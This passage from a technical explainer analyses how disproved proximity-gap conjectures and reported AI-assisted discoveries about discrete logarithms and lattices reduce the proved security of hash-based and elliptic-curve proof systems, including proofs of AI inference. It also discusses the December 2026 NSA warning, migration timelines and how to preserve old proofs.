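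A small example modulo 101 shows why one might expect few combinations of two tables to help a cheater. Let the codewords be the constant tables with four entries, and let f = (0, 0, −3, −5) and g = (0, 0, 1, 1). Then f + zg = (0, 0, z − 3, z − 5), which usually has two wrong entries. Setting z = 3 corrects one and z = 5 corrects the other, so only two of the 101 values help the cheater. In general, if a values of z help and the field has q elements, the combination adds a/q to the error.

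Larger distances are harder to analyse because each z might bring the combination close to a different codeword. In *Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved a gap for distances up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ. They conjectured that gaps continue almost to 1 − ρ, known as capacity. No test can go further, because some polynomial of degree less than k passes through any k entries, so every table matches some codeword in at least a fraction ρ of its entries.

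At the Johnson radius, a cheater passes each query with probability √ρ, so each query adds ½ · log₂(1/ρ) bits of security. At capacity, the probability is ρ and each query adds log₂(1/ρ) bits. The following table gives the figures for ρ = 1/4, ignoring the small margin that a real analysis leaves below each limit. The first row uses the unique-decoding radius, within which a prover's table can be close to only one codeword.

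| Limit of the analysis | Distance | Bits per query | Bits from 64 queries | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius (proved) | 37.5% | 0.68 | 43 | 189 |
| Johnson radius (proved) | 50% | 1 | 64 | 128 |
| Capacity (conjectured) | 75% | 2 | 128 | 64 |

The conjecture halved the number of queries, which make up most of a proof's length. The earlier estimate of 640 kilobytes for a 100-bit FRI proof is based on 50 queries worth two bits each. Under the proved bound, the same proof would need 100 queries and about 1.3 megabytes. *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) says that many projects simply assumed the range between the Johnson radius and capacity was safe.

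### Which conjectures fell?

Let η be the margin between capacity and the distance a system relies on. Under the original conjecture, the number of helpful values of z grows at most polynomially in n and 1/η. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) and *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) independently disproved this conjecture. Diamond and Gruen's counterexamples have rates that shrink towards zero, while a deployed system has a fixed rate such as 1/2 or 1/4.

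Ben-Sasson and colleagues disproved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which η stays fixed and a single power of n bounds the number of helpful values for every code. Their counterexamples have constant rates but use fields of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

In one of these counterexamples, ρ is 1/16. The tables f and g jointly match a pair of codewords in at most an eighth of their entries, yet for nearly every z, f + zg matches some codeword in a quarter of its entries. Each query then provides only two bits of security instead of three. Matching in a quarter of the entries corresponds to a distance of 3/4, which is exactly the Johnson radius for this rate. Just below that radius, the number of helpful values of z is at most proportional to n, but at the radius it can reach nearly n².

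The field in this example has only about n² elements. Ben-Sasson and colleagues say practical systems typically have 2^120 field elements and 2^20 table entries. To reach that ratio, their construction would need a rate of about 1/256, far lower than the rates above.

| Disproved conjecture | Who disproved it | What might still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps up to capacity, with polynomial dependence on n and 1/η | Crites and Stewart; Diamond and Gruen | Gaps up to a slightly lower limit, or only for rates above a fixed positive number |
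| Gaps at any fixed margin below capacity, with one power of n for all codes | Ben-Sasson and colleagues | The same statement for prime fields, or for carefully chosen evaluation points |
| Mutual correlated agreement up to capacity, a stronger property that WHIR uses | Crites and Stewart | The same property up to a slightly lower limit |
| Short lists of nearby codewords up to capacity, from DEEP-FRI, a variant of FRI | Crites and Stewart, using older results | Short lists up to a slightly lower limit |

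Prime fields became less promising in April 2026. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives counterexamples over prime fields in which the evaluation points form a multiplicative subgroup, a common choice because it makes the prover fast. They lie within a margin of capacity proportional to 1/log n. That margin shrinks as tables grow, so a proximity gap at a fixed distance below capacity remains possible.

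Proving such a gap will be difficult because a strong enough proximity gap beyond the Johnson radius would also improve known results on list decoding, the much older problem of how many codewords can lie near a single table. Crites and Stewart showed this, as did Ben-Sasson and colleagues.

### How many bits did deployed systems lose?

The loss depends on whether a designer adopts a repaired conjecture or keeps to what mathematicians have proved.

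Crites and Stewart's repaired conjectures apply only up to a distance called list-decoding capacity. Beyond it, a typical table has a huge number of codewords nearby. If field elements have b bits, the gap between this limit and 1 − ρ is less than 1/b. For ρ = 1/4 and 124-bit elements, the usable distance falls from 75% to about 74.3%, so 64 queries provide 125.6 bits of security instead of 128. Two more queries restore at least 128 bits. Mohnblatt similarly estimates that moving to the nearest settings not yet refuted makes proofs up to 2–3% longer.

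Many systems lose more security because they encode data in a small field, often of about 31 bits, and use a larger field only for the verifier's random values. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, describe an attack whose success depends on how many codewords lie near a table, and show that it affects settings used in practice. Recalculating the limit for a 31-bit field gives a usable distance of about 72.3%, at which 64 queries provide roughly 118 bits of security.

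Keeping to the Johnson radius halves the bits of security that come from queries. Consider a system with ρ = 1/2, 84 queries and 16 bits of grinding. Grinding makes the prover search for a number whose hash starts with 16 zeros before it learns the query positions, so each private retry takes a cheater about 2^16 hashes. Under the old conjecture, the system's designers could claim 84 + 16 = 100 bits, but they can prove at most 42 + 16 = 58. To prove 100 bits, they would have to double the number of queries. Mohnblatt estimates that this doubles the proof length and the verifier's work but hardly affects the prover's work.

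An advertised security level therefore means little unless the designer also states which distance the calculation assumes. The system has at least 58 bits of security, and the real figure could be close to 100. The conjecture concerned how codewords are arranged, so disproving it doesn't give a cheater an efficient way to find the bad tables, but the old calculation no longer rules out a cheater who finds them.

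None of the three groups forged a proof in a deployed system. Ben-Sasson and colleagues came closest, with a demonstration on a simple hash-based proof. The prover claims to have a function on a cycle of points that increases by 1 at every step. This claim is false, because after a full turn of, say, eight steps, the function would have to be 8 more than itself. A cheater who already has a table with enough codewords nearby can exploit it with probability at least about 1/n. In an example with ρ = 0.16, the cheater's tables match the code in 20% of entries instead of 16%, so each query adds 2.3 bits of security instead of 2.6. The example assumes a code that can have many codewords near one table at the Johnson radius, and only some Reed–Solomon codes can.

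According to the notes for a Zero Knowledge podcast interview with Fenzi and Sanso, the new results "slightly degrade conjectural security".

### Targets for proved security

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, wants to use zkVMs to check Ethereum's blocks. A forged proof could let an attacker create money from nothing. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) warned that a system advertised at 100 bits "might actually be 80" and announced targets that count only provable security.

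| Original deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | — | — | Add each system's circuits to soundcalc, the Foundation's security calculator |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Outline how the system combines its proofs |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Give a formal security argument for that combination |

The last target is hard to meet because it halves the permitted proof length, while extra queries make proofs longer. Kadianakis expected newer commitment schemes such as WHIR, along with some grinding, to make it achievable. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) later brought the deadline forward to early December to leave time for review before the holidays.

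A proved security level depends on more than the number of queries. A calculation posted on Cantina, a platform for security reviews, covers a system with ρ = 1/2 at the unique-decoding radius, where each query adds 0.415 bits. With 193 queries and 20 bits of grinding, the query phase reaches 100.1 bits. But the system also combines up to 30,000 columns of data using random values from a field of about 123.5 bits. That step loses 39.9 bits and regains 16 through grinding, which leaves 99.6. Because a cheater can attack the weaker part, the system falls just short of 100 bits, and more queries wouldn't help.

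Ben-Sasson and colleagues' November paper also lowered the proved limit on the number of helpful values below the Johnson radius from about n² to about n. For ρ = 1/4 and a distance of 41.7%, the limit is about 2,800n. With 2^20 table entries and 2^120 field elements, one random combination then adds about 2^-88 to the error, an improvement of more than 20 bits. Moving closer to the Johnson radius makes each query more effective, but the limit on helpful values rises steeply.

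### Attempts to close the gap

The Foundation also offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the prize's main challenges. In August, the Ethereum Foundation launched better.codes, a public contest based on one problem from that paper, and announced it in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). Contestants use AI agents to look for proofs of a higher security level for a particular Reed–Solomon problem, with a goal of 128 bits, and Lean verifies each submission. In the announcement, the Foundation acknowledges that deployed systems aiming for 128 bits have that full guarantee only if the conjectures hold.

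Some researchers have claimed bounds beyond the Johnson radius, but these don't yet give designers the missing bits of security. *FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Bound via Threshold Halving* (Chai and Fan, 2026) gives an error of (1 − δ/2) per query for tables at distance δ. Even at capacity this is (1 + ρ)/2, which is never smaller than √ρ, the error that the Johnson analysis already gives for the same tables. At ρ = 1/4, each query gives at most 0.68 bits under the new bound, compared with one bit under the Johnson analysis. In *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius* (2026), Chai and Fan claim a much stronger bound that would halve proof sizes. That bound is unconditional only for a restricted class of cheating tables and needs a new conjecture for the rest. A cheater can choose any table, so designers who used the bound would still depend on a conjecture.

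Changing the code is more promising. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed-Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (Jeronimo, Liu and Rajpal, 2026) proved proximity gaps almost up to capacity for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which bundle several consecutive values into each table entry. Larger entries make each query longer, so proof size shrinks less than the number of queries does.

*On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (2026) credits Jeronimo with a further result, which reaches capacity over prime fields with an error of n^c/q, where the exponent c depends on the margin below capacity. With n = 2^20 and q = 2^124, an exponent of 6 would leave four bits of security, and an exponent of 7 would leave none. The result could therefore answer a theoretical question without supporting the security levels that designers advertise.

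*Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (November 2026) still gives the Johnson radius as the limit of the classical results. It reduces a different loss by changing how the verifier combines tables. This lowers the error from about n/q with the standard method to about 1/q, which saves 20 bits for a table of 2^20 entries.

As of 5 December 2026, the Proximity Prize appears to be unclaimed, and no one seems to have published a list of which teams have met the 128-bit target.

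## What happens when the hard problem becomes easier?

Disproving the proximity-gap conjecture reduced the security of hash-based proofs by some bits, but it did not give anyone a way to forge them. A faster algorithm for a hard problem can be worse, because a cheater can run it. Researchers and AI models found several such algorithms in the second half of 2026. Most of those with published details are too slow to help a cheater at the sizes real systems use. The discoveries behind a US government warning in December are still secret.

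### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause contains at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the belief that, for some constant c above zero, any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the worst formulas with n variables. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own less than six hours later, both with proofs in Lean. These dates come from Satoru Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?", 2026), an article about elliptic-curve signatures.

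Both algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent divided by n shrinks toward zero as n grows, though possibly very slowly. Suppose an algorithm took 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps. The fastest earlier algorithms take about 2^(0.386n), so the new one would be faster only above about 63 million variables, where either would need around 2^(24 million) steps. The real threshold depends on constants in the proofs. On 31 October, Dias and Lima published estimates of the constants in OpenAI's proof, according to Kanno.

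A cheater can't attack an elliptic curve just by translating the problem into 3-SAT and running a 3-SAT algorithm. A straightforward formula for finding a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve has hundreds of millions of variables, mostly for the intermediate results of the arithmetic. Pollard's rho method, the standard attack, takes only about 2^128 steps. To match it, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to solve a formula with n variables in fewer than 2^(n/1,000,000) steps.

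### New algorithms for discrete logarithms

Researchers therefore applied the counting methods from the two refutations directly to elliptic curves. Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum used OpenAI's method in a paper with a version dated 29 October. Kaarelson used Anthropic's method and added a subexponential result on 1 November. On 24 November, Liu, Zhang and Ren posted an algorithm that needs no random choices, also using OpenAI's construction.

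For curves over a field whose prime has b bits, the Bochum algorithm's expected running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), according to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item from December 2026. The O hides a constant factor c in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2 and smaller terms ignored, the algorithm beats the old 2^(b/2) only when

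c · b/(log₂ b)^(1/4) < b/2, or log₂ b > 16c⁴.

The new algorithm helps only on curves of more than 65,536 bits if c is 1, and more than 2^256 bits if c is 2, which is more than any computer could store. At 256 bits, it helps only if c is below about 0.84. None of the papers estimates how much computation it would take to break P-256, the most widely used 256-bit curve, and kjfriedo notes that nobody has publicly recovered a private key.

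Kanno worked through Liu, Zhang and Ren's procedure for P-256. One step, an exhaustive search through combinations, would by itself take far more computation than Pollard's method. Kanno concluded on 30 November that the paper gives no reason to lower the estimate of about 128 bits for P-256, but did not rule out a faster way to do the search.

An attack on lattice problems shows how wide the gap between theory and practice can be. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, only slightly above polynomial. However, a group of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The speed-up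 appears as each structured component of the lattice grows, but the standards keep each component's size at 256 and add more components instead, which makes the attack much slower.

In July, an AI model had found a more practical attack, this one on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that the attack, found by Claude Mythos Preview working with one researcher, effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Halving a 128-bit strength leaves 64 bits, and 2^64 hash evaluations cost only about $45,000 in 2020. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No one had to replace HAWK because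 it had not been deployed.

### The December warning about current cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government and that affect some systems in current use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency did not specify which systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

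Two more announcements followed that week. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), dated 3 December, Google said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Google did not describe an attack. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. Constantin (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, that neither company will publish its methods.

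The more specific claims are second-hand. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post of 4 December, collects several. *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms. On 3 December, Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described P-256 as broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that may not be practical. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) repeated a rumour on 5 December that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 to N/3 bits but does not affect RSA, an older system that relies on factoring.

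On 2 December, the cryptography engineer Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups with about 2^256 elements. It still accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary options. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the announcements mentioned no major advance in quantum hardware.

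The same day, another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so the curve's absence now is weak evidence of a new attack. On 4 December, Andy Wang used the same history to speculate that the agency already knew of a weakness, in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026). The 2015 list requires 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but accepts 128 from RSA. In 2015, the NSA said it was looking beyond elliptic curves because of progress in quantum computing.

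Google's decision is harder to explain by history, because it singled out P-256 the day after the warning and continued to accept P-384. That makes a new weakness in P-256 more plausible, but doesn't show how large it would be. On 2 December, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, but the companies ruled out that connection three days later.

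### How many bits would elliptic curves lose?

Nobody has published how much computation the secret attack needs, so the only figure to convert is the rumoured one. The table compares it with figures for other possible attacks. The Bochum row assumes that c is 1 and there is no other hidden overhead.

| Running time on an N-bit curve | 256-bit curve | 384-bit curve | Can the error stay negligible? |
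|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(N/2), Pollard's method | 128 bits | 192 bits | Yes |
| 2^(N/3), rumoured | 85 bits | 128 bits | Yes |
| 2^(N/(log₂ N)^(1/4)), Bochum | 152 bits | 224 bits | Yes |
| Polynomial in N, Shor's quantum algorithm | — | — | No |

The rumoured attack would reduce P-256's security by 43 bits, but a proof's error would remain negligible in the formal sense because the attack's work, 2^(N/3) for an N-bit curve, still grows faster than any polynomial. Using a 384-bit curve would restore 128-bit security. Longer keys would add only a little to the work of Shor's algorithm, however.

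Cook estimates that the energy for an 85-bit attack would cost around $100 million, with rough calculations ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. At the 2020 price of renting graphics processors for hashing, 2^85 steps would cost about $94 billion, and $1 billion would buy only about 2^78 steps. Specialised machines would be much cheaper to run, so the number of bits an attacker could break for a given sum depends heavily on the hardware.

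### How a provider could prove a false result

Several systems for proving inference, including zkLLM, ZK-DeepSeek and NanoZK, use commitments that rely on discrete logarithms. A small Pedersen commitment shows what a provider could do if it could compute them. Suppose the commitment to two weights, a₁ and a₂, is a₁G₁ + a₂G₂, in a group with 101 elements. For the weights 25 and 37, this is 25G₁ + 37G₂. A provider who discovers that G₂ = 7G₁ can also open the commitment as 32 and 36, because

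25 + 7 · 37 = 32 + 7 · 36 = 284.

Real commitments cover millions of numbers, but a single such relation lets the provider change two of them together and make the committed polynomial take a false value at almost any point the verifier picks. In the earlier sumcheck example, the cheater failed because the last step required a value of 72 and the true value was 33. If that value came from a broken commitment, the provider could open it as 72 and the verifier would accept. The sumcheck itself would still be sound, but the commitment would no longer fix the value checked in its last step.

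NanoZK uses Pallas, a 255-bit curve, on which the rumoured attack would take about 2^85 steps. A cheater who could run that many steps could forge proofs at will. For a cheater limited to 2^64 steps, the new bound depends on how quickly the attack's chance of success grows with the number of steps. If the chance grows with the cube of that number, NanoZK's total error rises from 2^-121 to about 2^-57. If it grows only in proportion, the error rises to about 2^-15, or one in 31,000. The cheater has to succeed only once, because every proof uses the same public points.

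It is unknown whether the secret attack would work on commitments. That depends on what an attacker needs besides a public key, which int08h asks about. If the attack needs a large collection of signatures from one device, it wouldn't apply to Pedersen commitments, which involve no signatures. If it needs a huge table computed once for P-256, an attacker would have to compute another for Pallas. If it needs nothing else and works on every curve, it would threaten both elliptic-curve families of commitments.

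Pairing-based schemes have an additional weakness. Anyone who computes the discrete logarithm of sG learns the setup secret s and can then open KZG commitments to false values. Similarly, anyone who learned the hidden setup values in Groth16 could forge proofs.

| Commitment family | Effect of easy discrete logarithms | Possible replacement | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Reveals the secrets of the setup | Larger pairing curve with a new setup, or hash-based commitments | From 128 bytes for a Groth16 proof to hundreds of kilobytes with hashes |
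| Discrete-logarithm | Lets provers open commitments to false values | 384-bit curve, or hash-based commitments | From 1.3 to 1.9 kilobytes for about 2^20 values on a larger curve; up to 1.3 megabytes with hashes |
| Hash-based | None | None needed | None |

The sizes for hash-based commitments assume 100 bits of security. With a 384-bit curve, each field multiplication takes about 2.25 times as much work by the schoolbook method, and designers may have to rebuild their circuits for the new field. Hash-based systems avoid elliptic-curve arithmetic and can use smaller fields, so longer proofs don't necessarily take longer to generate.

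### Switching before the break

A provider that changes its commitment scheme must publish a new commitment to its weights. If an evaluator has tested the model behind the old commitment, the provider can prove that both commitments contain the same weights, but it must do so while the old commitment is still binding. Once the provider can open the old commitment in two ways, it can "prove" that a different model is the tested one, so the evaluator would have to test the model again.

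Websites are easier to move because their certificates expire. According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but nearly all of these will expire before Chrome's deadline. Most sites will replace theirs at an ordinary renewal.

Larger migrations take longer. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the migration deadline for US federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly.

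### When does a proof expire?

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once somebody breaks the encryption, but a proof that was checked before a break remains reliable. Suppose a customer accepted a proof in 2024, when nobody could compute discrete logarithms on its curve, and somebody learned how in 2026. The customer can still rely on the proof, because the provider could not have used the later discovery to forge it. But suppose a regulator finds the same file in an archive in 2030, without a reliable date. Passing every check no longer shows the regulator that the claim is true, because somebody might have forged the file in 2029.

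A customer can preserve the evidence by publishing a hash of the proof in a public log that many people copy. Anyone can then confirm that the proof existed by the date the hash was published, as long as the hash function remains secure. A timestamp signed with a P-256 key would be a poor choice, because somebody who broke P-256 could forge the timestamp as well.

The proof itself must date from before the problem became easier. An old commitment is not enough, because a provider could publish a Pedersen commitment in 2024, learn the relation between its points in 2026, and only then open it to different weights. Hash commitments are safer. A method for finding two new files with the same hash doesn't let the provider find a different file that matches a hash it published years ago, because that is a harder problem.

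The customer must also know when the break happened, but whoever first finds an attack may keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses "in recent months", before the public warning, and Andy Wang suspects that the NSA had known for more than a decade. This is especially awkward for proofs of inference because AI developers are the provers, and in this case they knew about the weaknesses before their customers did.

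A provider that has kept the weights and inputs can replace an undated proof with a new one that rests on a different assumption, but doing this for a large archive takes a lot of computation. DeepProve reached 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 on one machine. At that rate, re-proving a million 500-token answers would take about five and a half years.

Statistical soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard, so no later discovery can weaken the error bound of Freivalds' check. But a record of the check is convincing only to people who trust that the customer chose the vector at random. The false-positive bound for Christ and Gunn's watermark would also still hold, even if someone found a fast way to solve LPN.
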